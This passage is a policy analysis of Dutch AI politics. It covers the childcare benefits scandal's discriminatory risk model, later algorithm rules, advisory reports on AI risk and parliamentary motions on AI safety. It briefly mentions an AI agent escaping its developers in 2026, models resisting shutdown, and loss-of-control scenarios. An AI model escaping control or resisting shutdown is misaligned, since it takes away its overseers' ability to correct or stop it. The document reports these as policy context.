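The tax authority said it wanted to catch mistakes early so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year. This aim was sensible because the repayments caused most of the harm.

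The nationality indicator only separated Dutch from non-Dutch applicants, and anyone with both a Dutch and a foreign passport counted as Dutch. Being non-Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. Documents show that the model used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority has said that the model used it from 2013. The authority says it dropped the indicator because retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict mistakes.

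The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this was discrimination. Non-Dutch applicants faced more checks than Dutch applicants in comparable positions, and the tax authority could not justify the difference. It could have used an indicator of whether applicants met the residence conditions for the benefit instead of nationality. The regulator did not find enough evidence to call it racial discrimination. Amnesty International called it racial profiling, arguing that nationality is closely tied to ethnicity.

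In August 2021 the government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence was odd because the state secretary responsible had already endorsed the regulator's conclusions, as she recalled in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 50 applications in each group contain a mistake. The tax authority checks every application that scores 0.8 or more. The model adds 0.1 for applicants who are not Dutch, so their applications are checked if they score 0.7 or more on the other indicators.

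The other indicators produce the same distribution of scores in both groups. In each group, 19 of the 950 correct applications score at least 0.8 on these indicators, and another 57 score between 0.7 and 0.8. Of the 50 incorrect applications, 10 score at least 0.8 and another 15 score between 0.7 and 0.8.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct applications | 950 | 950 |
| Correct applications checked | 19 (2%) | 76 (8%) |
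| Incorrect applications | 50 | 50 |
| Incorrect applications checked | 10 (20%) | 25 (50%) |

Dutch and non-Dutch parents make mistakes equally often, but non-Dutch parents who did nothing wrong are four times as likely to face a check. About 25% of the checks on non-Dutch parents find a mistake, compared with 34% of the checks on Dutch parents.

Staff would find 25 mistakes among non-Dutch parents and 10 among Dutch parents, which gives the opposite impression. If they treated every unchecked application as correct and retrained the model on these results, non-Dutch parents would appear two and a half times as likely to make mistakes, and the results would seem to confirm the bias. The real model did not stay in such a loop, because retraining eventually led to the removal of the indicator.

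### How much harm did the model do?

If caseworkers received only the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, the model selected about 7,200 between 2013 and 2018. The government later recognised 43,753 parents as victims. This comparison is rough because the rule of checking every application scored above 0.8 may have produced more cases. But the compensation scheme also covers years before the model existed, so the model cannot have caused all of the harm.

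The demand for full repayment came from the law and from how officials and judges read it, so removing the model would not have changed it. Parliament had passed the law and pressed for tougher action against fraud. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted that a parent who had not paid the whole contribution was entitled to nothing. The court then allowed the tax authority to take the parent's circumstances into account.

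Officials also discriminated without using the model. They called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest" and selected them by hand. People from the Dutch Caribbean normally have Dutch nationality, so the model's nationality indicator would not have singled them out.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. In July 2017 the tax authority falsely told the regulator that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled the regulator several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. Nextens also reported that the regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

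Journalists have often simplified this history. An article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website called the affair a "machine learning scandal" and said that a machine learning system had been used before more than 20,000 families were wrongly accused. Amnesty was more careful, describing the model as a small but important part of the affair.

The model still mattered because a small mistake could ruin a family financially, which made any check dangerous. In the invented example, non-Dutch parents with a minor error would be two and a half times as likely as Dutch parents to have it discovered, and so to face ruin. A fairer repayment rule would have removed most of this risk, whereas changing only the model would have spread it more evenly between the groups.

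### The cabinet's resignation and the compensation

The affair became widely known in 2018. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten spent years getting information out of the government. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the cabinet, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte won the election two months later and formed another cabinet.

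A second, broader inquiry into fraud policy reported in February 2024 that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law, and that something similar could happen again.

The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Sandra Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of compensation, reported in *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and that the average award to recognised victims was about €40,400. As a lawyer at the tax authority in 2017, Palmen had written an internal memo advising it to compensate a group of parents, but it ignored her.

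By early 2026 the government had finished almost all of these first assessments. Official answers to MPs, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), put the cost up to the end of 2025 at about €6.9 billion, of which only about €1.7 billion was basic compensation. About 19,000 parents had claimed further damages by March 2026, and the government had settled 3,300 of these claims. Judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it had missed the deadline in 14,083 cases.

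The government wants to finish compensating victims by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation that handles many of the damage claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). That month victims also learned that the government would not, for now, reassess the files of all children taken from their homes, despite a promise to do so (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. On 3 December MPs from three parties asked questions about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

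The number of victims is in doubt. The newspaper NRC found that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people closely involved in the assessments. If NRC is right, nearly half of the recognised victims did not qualify, and the generous scheme delayed help for the more than 20,000 who did.

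### SyRI and the rules that followed

The courts had stopped another government system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), before the cabinet fell. SyRI let public bodies combine data on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits to flag people who might be committing fraud. Several organisations and two well-known writers sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

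The state had refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The court did not rule out government use of such technology with better safeguards. The government did not appeal. The regulator published its findings about the benefits model five months after the ruling, and politicians soon discussed the two cases together.

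After the cabinet fell, the government and parliament introduced three main measures:

- **A register.** The government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Publication was voluntary at first, so an agency could leave out the system most likely to embarrass it.
- **Impact assessments.** In 2021 researchers at Utrecht University produced a human rights assessment for the Interior Ministry, known as IAMA. It takes officials through questions about a system's purpose, data, workings and effect on rights. In 2022 the House asked the government to make such assessments compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to judge people or make decisions about them.
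- **A supervisor.** The data protection authority opened a unit for coordinating the supervision of algorithms in January 2023. It reports regularly on risks across the country and works with other regulators, but it did not take over their powers.

Amnesty had asked for stronger measures, namely binding assessments and a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions with a major effect on people. A register entry or a completed questionnaire can help an outsider find a bad system, but neither stops an agency from using it.

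After a debate on the second inquiry in January 2025, the House passed a motion asking agencies to document what each risk model is based on, including its indicators and safeguards (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Hersteloperatie kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2025). It also passed a motion by Omtzigt and Jesse Six Dijkstra calling for a scientific standard that would make government models and algorithms public and traceable. Omtzigt immediately pointed out that the government had called that motion premature and advised against it. But the House rejected a motion that only asked for a fuller response to the inquiry's advice to raise the data protection authority's budget. All four governing parties voted against it.

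### Students, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Similar cases kept appearing, including one at DUO, the agency that pays student grants. DUO used a risk profile to find students who might be falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Students scored higher if they were young, in vocational education or registered close to their parents' address. The profile did not include nationality, but DUO accused students with a migration background far more often than others. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) called the system discriminatory. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The profile was a simple set of human-written rules, so a ban on self-learning algorithms would not have covered it.

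From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank people on welfare for investigation. The model's many inputs included age, sex and command of Dutch. The city stopped using the model after its own auditors criticized it.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city left out nationality, sex and age, tested for bias and consulted welfare recipients, many of whom opposed the project. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Developers corrected this by giving some training examples more weight. In a live trial in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the right cases, and the city then dropped it.

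Amsterdam's trial is the most encouraging of these cases because the city found the problem and stopped. It also gives the strongest reason to doubt that a careful team can easily make such a model fair. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

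### Did the affair make politicians more open to warnings about advanced AI?

The childcare benefits scandal probably shaped Dutch AI politics. It made algorithms a subject for every party, including those in government. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2020), the VVD's members on the finance committee said the regulator's findings had shocked them. The scandal also gave some MPs a reason to specialise in algorithms. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz co-authored the 2022 motion on compulsory impact assessments and later submitted the motion on AI safety research.

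The affair also taught politicians what can happen when they ignore warnings. In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the WRR and the National Ombudsman, warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The government took years to act. An MP who remembers this may be less inclined to wait for proof that advanced AI is dangerous. The caseworker who could not see the reason for a score is also a useful example for introducing interpretability, although the models safety researchers study are far more complicated.

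But the affair also gave politicians a fixed idea of an AI problem: a public body using a biased system against vulnerable people. The measures they adopted fit that problem. The algorithm register can show parents that a city uses a scoring model, but it doesn't help parliament find out whether a company in California is training a system it may lose control of. The student grants case and the slow compensation have kept the older problem on the agenda, so the same few spokespeople have to divide their time between it and the risks of future AI. Some of them may also find it hard to put a possible future disaster ahead of people still waiting for their money, an objection Dutch critics of extinction warnings also make.

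Campaigners seem to have noticed this, judging by Joep Meindertsma's changes to the 2023 petition. The Dutch public was probably easier to persuade about discrimination than about extinction, though that might have been true without the scandal too.

The House passed a motion on AI safety research, which is evidence against the strongest version of the second argument, because politicians who cared only about discrimination would have had little reason to support it. The motion is weaker evidence for the first argument, because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and would have attracted their attention anyway. The affair probably influenced what politicians asked for more than whether they would listen. They usually asked for transparency, assessments and supervision, and a call for more research is much closer to these than a call to stop training.

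The scandal may also have made the campaigners' larger proposals harder to accept. It led many Dutch people to distrust government agencies that collect data in secret and make decisions they cannot explain. A pause or a treaty would depend on agencies with wide powers, and politicians who took the scandal seriously would want to know who would oversee their inspectors.

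## What the government's advisers say about AI risk

Since 2021 the cabinet has received several long reports on AI from advisers who study long-term issues. These advisers worry about biased systems, disinformation and, increasingly, dependence on American technology companies. They write very little about the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced AI system.

### How advice reaches ministers and MPs

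The cabinet can ask advisory councils for advice, as it did with the WRR on "AI and public values". The WRR's answer, *Opgave AI* (2021), went to Prime Minister Mark Rutte on 5 November 2021. On foreign policy, the cabinet and parliament can turn to the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV). According to its *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), the AIV was set up under a 1998 law and produced 125 reports and 40 shorter letters of advice in its first 25 years. It also leaves room for unsolicited advice, according to its *Werkprogramma 2026-2028*.

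Clingendael, an international affairs think tank in The Hague, wrote its 2025 report on AI for the intelligence service AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI).

The cabinet does not have to follow any of this advice. It usually replies to a council in a document for parliament that goes through the recommendations one by one. Replies can be slow. The AIV waited almost six months for a reply to its 2025 letter on AI. The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'* mentions a trade mission of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so the WRR must have waited at least ten months.

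MPs can take up advisers' recommendations themselves. The WRR recommended a coordination centre for AI, and in March 2023 two opposition MPs, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023), proposed a motion asking the cabinet to set one up. An advisory report is useful to the opposition because it supplies a demand that didn't come from a political party. Other MPs asked, in a motion listed in the Dutch government's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, whether a Dutch body could give quick advice on AI developments that cannot wait for new rules.

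### The WRR's comparison with electricity

The WRR describes AI as a "system technology", like electricity or the combustion engine. Such a technology is used everywhere, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible. The WRR thinks it is pointless to try to list all the public values that AI might affect, just as it would have been pointless in 1900 to try to list everything that electricity would change. Instead, it sets five long-term tasks and draws lessons for each from earlier technologies.

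| Task | Question | Lesson from history | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What is AI? | The word "electrocution" linked electricity with death | Educate the public and set up algorithm registers |
| Contextualisation | How will it work in practice? | Cars needed roads and petrol stations | Choose areas for Dutch AI; train and certify its users |
| Engagement | Who should be involved? | Roads built for cars pushed out people without one | Help civil society groups deal with AI |
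| Regulation | What rules are needed? | Seat belts, driving tests and airbags came gradually | Plan laws on surveillance and concentrated power |
| Positioning | Where does the country stand internationally? | Railways helped Prussia defeat France | Work through the EU and prepare for information warfare |

The cabinet agreed with most of this, though it accepted the WRR's description of AI more readily than its request for a plan. It promised an algorithm register, eventually with a legal duty to use it, and €2 million a year to improve the public's digital knowledge. But it refused to choose particular sectors for Dutch AI, and it saw no point in making broad choices about regulation in advance.

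The comparison with electricity is a good argument against waiting. The WRR says that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, because companies will meanwhile decide how society uses the technology, and their choices may become almost impossible to reverse. A government with more expertise would also be better prepared for dangers that the report doesn't discuss.

The comparison works less well for extreme risks. Car safety improved over decades, partly because people studied crashes and changed the rules. Society can learn this way only if it survives its first serious mistakes, and by definition it would not recover from an existential catastrophe. Unlike electricity, an AI agent can also have a goal and plan its own steps towards it.

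### The WRR on superintelligence and alignment

The WRR deals with the fear of superintelligence under its first task, demystification. The WRR's short animation *Five tasks for embedding AI in society* (2023) describes this task as "puncturing unrealistic doomsday scenarios" and overly high expectations, though the report itself is more careful.

The WRR calls the idea that AI will soon equal humans a myth. It argues that public demonstrations make AI look more capable than it is. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but nearly 95% of the answers in that quiz are titles of Wikipedia pages. A cancer centre in Texas later dropped Watson because some of its medical recommendations were unsafe. Success at a narrow task is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, which the WRR thought would need further fundamental breakthroughs.

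However, the WRR rejects AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It sides with Stuart Russell, who pointed out that companies are spending large sums to build AGI. Russell found it odd that people building a train bound for a cliff would reassure everyone that it will run out of fuel first.

The report also calls it a myth that a malign AI could turn against humanity. It quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not bring a desire for power. It adds that such speculation distracts people from more serious threats.

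It then describes one of those threats, a machine that is very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Russell compares this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The report also takes a more practical example from Russell, a social media algorithm whose goal was to get more clicks. People with extreme views are easier to predict, so the algorithm steered users towards more extreme content. The report uses "value alignment" to mean designing AI with goals that match people's own, which is closer to the engineering meaning than to the loose one common in Dutch policy texts.

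AI safety researchers argue nearly the same thing. The machine in Bostrom's example that turns the solar system into a calculator has no malice either, and the WRR retells his similar story about a machine that makes paper clips. The report dismisses the film version of the danger but accepts the reasoning behind the serious one. It differs from the campaigners mainly on how soon the danger could arrive.

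That part of the report is out of date. In 2021 the WRR could still write that all existing AI was narrow, meaning that each system focused on a specific task. A year later the public was using one chatbot to write letters, explain tax rules and correct computer code.

The WRR's interest in alignment also had little effect on its advice. None of its ten main recommendations is about alignment research or testing the most advanced models. In its reply, the cabinet mentions "unfounded fears and doom scenarios" but not the passage on badly chosen goals.

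Haroon Sheikh, the first-named author of the report's English edition, *Mission AI* (Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers), now holds the Netherlands' seat on the expert panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which discusses loss of control at length. The report he co-wrote is the country's best-known attempt to demystify AI.

### What parliament wanted from the Rathenau Instituut

In 2023 the Rathenau Instituut published a scan of generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. The cabinet sent the scan to the House with its own vision on generative AI, presented in January 2024.

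The Dutch government listed the questions the two documents were supposed to settle. A state secretary had promised a study of AI's impact on society after a question from an MP. Motions had asked for an overall view of the potential and risks of generative AI, and for an inventory of its possible harm to Dutch society. Another called for every ministry to examine the effects on jobs and on its own work.

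These questions are broad enough to include a loss of control over AI, but none mentions it. They gave the institute more reason to study schools, workplaces and public services than the behaviour of future AI systems. Such questions matter a great deal to the institute because its job is to inform parliament, so campaigners who want it to study extreme risk could start by persuading an MP to ask about it.

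Clingendael uses the institute's later figures on research spending to show that the Netherlands spent 2.23% of its national income on research and development in 2023, less than Germany or the United States. It recommends raising this to at least 3%.

### The AIV and dependence on American companies

In a letter to the foreign minister on 17 June 2025, the AIV (2025) said that public unease came partly from some experts' portrayal of AI as an existential danger to humanity, and also from the speed of change and a feeling of "loss of control". Its next sentence was about the country's dependence on a few large technology companies, most of them American. The AIV thus used "loss of control" to mean that society cannot keep up with technology, whereas safety researchers use it to mean that nobody can stop an AI system.

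The letter's main argument is that these companies have taken over some of the power of states. They own undersea cables, satellites and the data used to train AI. Microsoft and Amazon were each worth about twice the annual output of the Dutch economy. Some companies provide services in wars, as Starlink has in Ukraine, and can threaten to withdraw them. Fourteen of the world's twenty largest technology companies are American, and only one, ASML, is Dutch.

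The timing explains much of this emphasis. Donald Trump had returned to the White House that January, and in February his vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at the AI summit in Paris. The AIV expected the American government to give safe and responsible AI a lower priority. Europe would then have to enforce its rules against companies it depended on.

The AIV is cautious about the evidence on present harms, which is mixed. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election because of large-scale online manipulation involving AI, but European legal experts who examined the case did not identify AI as the decisive factor. In its letter, the AIV also finds little scientific support for the common claim that AI lowers the quality of the media.

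The AIV wanted the Netherlands to help lead a group of European countries in building their own AI capacity. It also proposed a diplomatic strategy against disruptive autonomous systems worldwide, in line with a motion the House had passed in 2024. This proposal is the closest the AIV came to what the campaigners want, although "disruptive" could describe weapons or propaganda bots as well as AI beyond human control.

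The Dutch government (2025) replied on 12 December that it fully endorsed the analysis and was already working on an international AI strategy. The ministers describe AGI as a breakthrough that the United States and China are spending huge sums to reach first, but say nothing about what might go wrong if either succeeds. They promise to reduce risky dependencies and call cooperation with the United States on AI essential, but don't explain how they would choose if the two conflicted. The AIV had asked for a single point of contact for international cooperation on AI, but the cabinet offered a competence centre and working groups between ministries.

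### Clingendael's three futures

Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025), in *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*, looked three to five years ahead. With help from experts at a workshop, they identified two main uncertainties: whether the Netherlands would have access to the best AI, and how far AI would spread through daily life. They then wrote three stories about possible futures.

In the first scenario, powerful AI is freely available, although it has developed more slowly than some people had hoped. Unknown attackers use a swarm of drones to set fire to container ships in Rotterdam. In the second, AI agents are everywhere, and many junior lawyers and programmers lose their jobs. In the third, only the United States and China have advanced systems, and Europe has to obey one of them to keep its access. The team estimated how badly each scenario would affect the six interests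 in the Dutch national security strategy.

| Future | High impact on | Medium impact on | Low impact on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open AI for everyone | None | Territory, people's safety, the economy, the environment, stability at home | International law |
| AI agents everywhere | The environment, stability at home, international law | Territory, people's safety, the economy | None |
| Dependence on the US or China | All six | None | None |

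Dependence ranks worst on this scale. But Gomes and colleagues put AGI "explicitly outside the scope" and assumed that current trends in narrow AI would continue. They never compared dependence with losing control of an AI, so the table cannot show that dependence is worse. They also write that "the real risk is not AI itself" but how people build it into society. Their scenarios cannot support that claim because they exclude AGI.

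In Clingendael's third story, China sends software updates to Russian power plants and logistics centres, and robots there stop obeying Russian commands and wait for instructions from Beijing. The story describes one government taking control of machines from another, whereas the campaigners most fear scenarios in which no government would be in control.

Even so, some of the advice would help against both dangers. Gomes and colleagues want licences for highly autonomous machines and independent checks on their software updates. They also expect better algorithms to soon make compute thresholds useless, which is a particular problem for PauseAI's fixed limit.

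### Why extreme risk gets so little weight

Only the WRR explains why it gives extreme risk little attention. It thought AGI was far off and that exaggerated fear could make people reject a useful technology. The AIV mentions the danger only briefly, and Clingendael excludes AGI from its analysis. The lack of discussion from these two is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. It doesn't support the campaigners either, since advisers who considered the danger urgent would probably have found a way to discuss it.

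The risks that advisers emphasise depend largely on their remit. A council on foreign policy studies relations between states, and an intelligence service wants to know who might attack the country. Advisers can also find evidence of present harms, but not of a future loss of control. Gomes and colleagues, for example, cite the childcare benefits scandal as a warning about biased algorithms and poor oversight. Dependence on foreign technology is also easier to advise on because a Dutch minister can act on it, for example by buying European software or helping to pay for an AI computing facility in Groningen.

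These remedies could make a pause harder to achieve. The more a government spends on catching up, the less it will want to stop, and a European laboratory at the frontier would be one more competitor to bring into a treaty. Gomes and colleagues use "pause" to mean a delay to the EU's AI Act. They urge governments to resist the companies and politicians calling for one, and PauseAI would presumably agree.

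A European AI industry could also help the campaigners. The Observatory's treaty depends on public institutes with enough expertise to inspect advanced models, and a country that only buys AI from abroad will struggle to train inspectors. Such a country would also have less influence over what the limits are.

### The international strategy and the events of 2026

The international strategy that the cabinet promised in December 2025 has since come out. It aims to protect Dutch knowledge, infrastructure and investments, strengthen the governance of AI and make the country more resilient to threats that use AI, including military ones. These priorities are close to those of the AIV and Clingendael. The strategy relies on existing partnerships and selective work with like-minded countries, so it would be poorly suited to pursuing a treaty that has to include China.

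The events of 2026 have made the advisers' choice of subject harder to defend, above all the agent's escape, which led OpenAI to interrupt its training in September. Clingendael's scenarios run to about 2030, and anyone updating them for the intelligence service would need a good reason to leave out an AI that escapes its developers.

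## How the House of Representatives has dealt with advanced AI

In March 2023 a member of the House of Representatives asked for research on AI safety, and by June 2026 another was calling for a non-proliferation treaty. The requests the House approved in between were mostly for plans, studies and advice.

### The motion on AI safety research

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, whose party D66 was then in government, introduced her motion on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), she noted that AI was developing ever faster and brought both opportunities and challenges. She cited a warning by the WRR that AI should agree with society's norms and values, which she called "AI alignment". She concluded that this required new research, also known as "AI safety" research, and asked the government to consider how it could encourage such research,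 for example through NWO, the Dutch Research Council.

This request is modest, since a government can consider how to encourage research without spending anything. A few sentences in a letter would satisfy it. The request is also broad, because Dekker-Abdulaziz used "alignment" in the looser Dutch sense, which covers studies of prejudice in chatbots as well as studies of why models resist shutdown. Her text does not mention extinction or loss of control, so members who thought such fears absurd could still support it.

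According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the House had already passed the motion when Stuart Russell spoke at Pakhuis de Zwijger. It is less clear how each party voted, because Dekker-Abdulaziz did not introduce the motion in that day's debate on AI, and the party-by-party record of the votes on that debate does not include it.

It is also hard to tell who gave Dekker-Abdulaziz the idea for her motion. The WRR is the only source she named, but none of its ten main recommendations was about alignment research, so someone had turned a passage in its report into a request. The Observatory is an obvious candidate, because it had proposed more money for AI safety research in a national newspaper the year before and had met several MPs and their assistants. But the idea could also have come from the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which appeared only six days before the motion and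 asked for public funding of AI safety research as well as a pause. Dekker-Abdulaziz was later on the programme of the Observatory's second evening, which shows that the two were in contact after the motion but doesn't show whether they were in contact before it.

### Two minutes each

That day's AI debate was a "two-minute debate", a short plenary session that follows a committee meeting and gives each speaker two minutes, mainly to introduce motions. The committee had met on 25 January to discuss the cabinet's reply to the WRR (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Only three members spoke in the plenary, according to the official transcript (Tweede Kamer, *Kunstmatige intelligentie*).

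Van Weerdenburg, of the radical-right PVV, wanted the cabinet to start carrying out the WRR's advice immediately. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD said her party had requested the debate to discuss AI's benefits, for instance in healthcare, as well as its risks. But recent news had alarmed her. Chatbots had told users that they wanted to be human, and that morning De Telegraaf had reported on a suicide in Belgium that a chatbot had allegedly encouraged.

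Van Weerdenburg asked what those users had typed in first, suggesting that someone might have told the chatbot to pretend it was a person trapped inside a machine. She asked her colleagues not to act as if AI could already think and speak on its own. Rajkowski replied that a chatbot's answers should always fit Dutch norms and values, whatever the input, and that it should refuse to write a discriminatory algorithm. Rajkowski's position is close to what Dekker-Abdulaziz meant by alignment in the motion she introduced the same day, which suggests that members were thinking more about chatbots giving unacceptable answers than about machines escaping control.

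Dekker-Abdulaziz spoke last. She described a race between the big technology companies, warned of fraud in schools and upheaval in the labour market, and called the government's 2019 action plan for AI badly out of date.

The economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, then gave her verdict on the three motions. The House voted a week later.

| Motion | Request | Minister's verdict | Vote on 4 April 2023 |
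|---|---|---|---|
| No. 996, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga | Set up the AI coordination centre the WRR had recommended | Advised against | Rejected |
| No. 997 (later 1002), Rajkowski | List the possible harm of AI to Dutch society, and ask organisations how they will reduce the risks before the EU's AI Act applies | Up to the House | Adopted |
| No. 998 (later 1003), Dekker-Abdulaziz | Write an overall vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products | Up to the House | Adopted |

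Adriaansens said she supported the purpose of the coordination centre but others were already doing the work. The cabinet had a state secretary for digitalisation, the data protection authority had a unit for algorithms, and more than 500 organisations belonged to the Netherlands AI Coalition. Van Weerdenburg answered that these arrangements let the ministry set its own pace, and she wanted someone who would press the minister to act.

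Before the vote, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz signed each other's motions. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), every party except Groep Van Haga, a small breakaway group on the right, then supported both. The four governing parties and the far-right Forum voor Democratie voted down the coordination centre, which every other party supported, from the Socialist Party to the PVV. The parties hardly disagreed about AI itself, but they were divided over whether the government should take on a new body it didn't want.

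### From vote to closure

A motion that passes still has to go through the ministry. Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion for an overall vision left a clear trail:

1. On 7 October 2022 the cabinet replied to the WRR, eleven months after receiving its report.
2. On 25 January 2023 the committee debated the reply.
3. On 28 March Dekker-Abdulaziz introduced the motion, and the minister left it to the House.
4. On 4 April the House adopted it.
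5. On 18 January 2024 the cabinet sent its vision on generative AI.
6. On 16 February the committee sent written questions about the vision.
7. On 27 June the state secretary answered them, as Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) records.

Almost fifteen months passed between the vote and the last of these answers. In that time OpenAI released several new models, and the EU finished negotiating the AI Act.

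The cabinet sent its vision with a list, *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen die betrekking hebben op de overheidsbrede visie*, of the motions it considered wholly or partly dealt with. The list includes both motions adopted on 4 April but not the motion on AI safety research, so the cabinet did not treat the vision, its main document on the subject, as an answer to that motion. It may have answered in a letter on science policy instead, which the motion's wording would have made easy. The motion is evidence that AI safety had become a respectable phrase in The Hague, but it does not show that any researcher received a grant.

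Ministers also make the first judgment on whether they have done enough to settle a motion or promise. The upper house, the Senate (Eerste Kamer), keeps a public record of this process. In June 2024 a state secretary told the Senate which AI motions and promises she regarded as settled, and *Brief van de staatssecretaris van BZK over de voortgang en afdoening* (Eerste Kamer, 2024) includes the staff's advice to senators on each one. One motion had asked what laws would improve democratic control over algorithms and when the government would introduce them. The state secretary pointed to the AI Act, the algorithm register and an unfinished study, and called the matter closed. She also seemed to assume that another motion was closed, although the Senate still listed it as "not carried out" and GroenLinks-PvdA had written that it was dissatisfied.

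A minister can answer a new request by describing existing policy. This is less likely to work if members remember what they asked for and have time to object.

### An impact study for every ministry

In September 2023, during the general debate on the budget, Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pan-European party Volt, submitted a motion requesting that each ministry study how AI, and the government's own use of it, would affect future jobs, policymaking and the way people work. The organisers of the petition "Politiek, neem controle over AI" had asked for nearly the same thing in June. No other motion that year matches one of the campaigners' requests so closely, so the petition is a plausible source, though Dassen could easily have had the idea independently.

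Prime Minister Mark Rutte called the proposal too bureaucratic. The House adopted it anyway, by a large majority according to the trade publication Computable, which also reported that the caretaker cabinet was not eager to start. By Dassen's account, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen then answered it only with a general letter that named the main risks and promised to watch developments closely. Dassen wrote the motion, so he is not a neutral judge of the response, but the cabinet's own list supports part of his complaint. In that list, the cabinet counts its vision on generative AI as a full or partial answer, though this is a single vision for the whole government rather than a study by each ministry.

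### People losing their grip

Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024) made the clearest statement about control of AI in their amended motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.* They warned that people could lose control of advanced autonomous systems, and that AI could disrupt society through automated cyber-sabotage, mass surveillance or large disinformation campaigns.

They asked the government to work out how AI could threaten Dutch society and the democratic state, and which protective measures would suit the Netherlands. They also asked it to write an international strategy for the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide.

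The word "development" matters because most Dutch policy on AI deals with what people do with a finished system, while the campaigners want governments to intervene before some systems exist. The signatories were a broad group, with Jesse Six Dijkstra from the centrist New Social Contract, Don Ceder from the ChristenUnie, Rajkowski from the VVD and Barbara Kathmann from GroenLinks-PvdA. Rajkowski had sat on the Observatory's panel with Russell the year before and asked for a follow-up meeting. Her signature is the best sign that the event had a lasting effect on one of its guests, though she was already working on the risks of AI before it.

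The motion passed, and the cabinet promised the strategy but was still working on it nineteen months later, according to the *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The letter's examples of Dutch diplomacy on autonomous systems are military. The Netherlands organised the first international summit on responsible military AI in 2023 and initiated the first UN resolution on the subject, which countries adopted by a large majority in 2024. This experience would be useful in negotiating a wider agreement, but the Netherlands has not yet tried to stop anyone from building AI.

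The strategy has since come out, and it goes a fair way towards meeting the motion's first request. The second request, for diplomacy against the development of dangerous systems, is a smaller part of the strategy, which focuses on Dutch security and influence.

### Three years of asking for an AI council

After rejecting the coordination centre in April 2023, the House considered a milder proposal from Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz. They asked only for a study of whether an advisory body could help the government respond to AI developments that cannot wait for new laws. The cabinet considered its January 2024 vision at least a partial response to this request.

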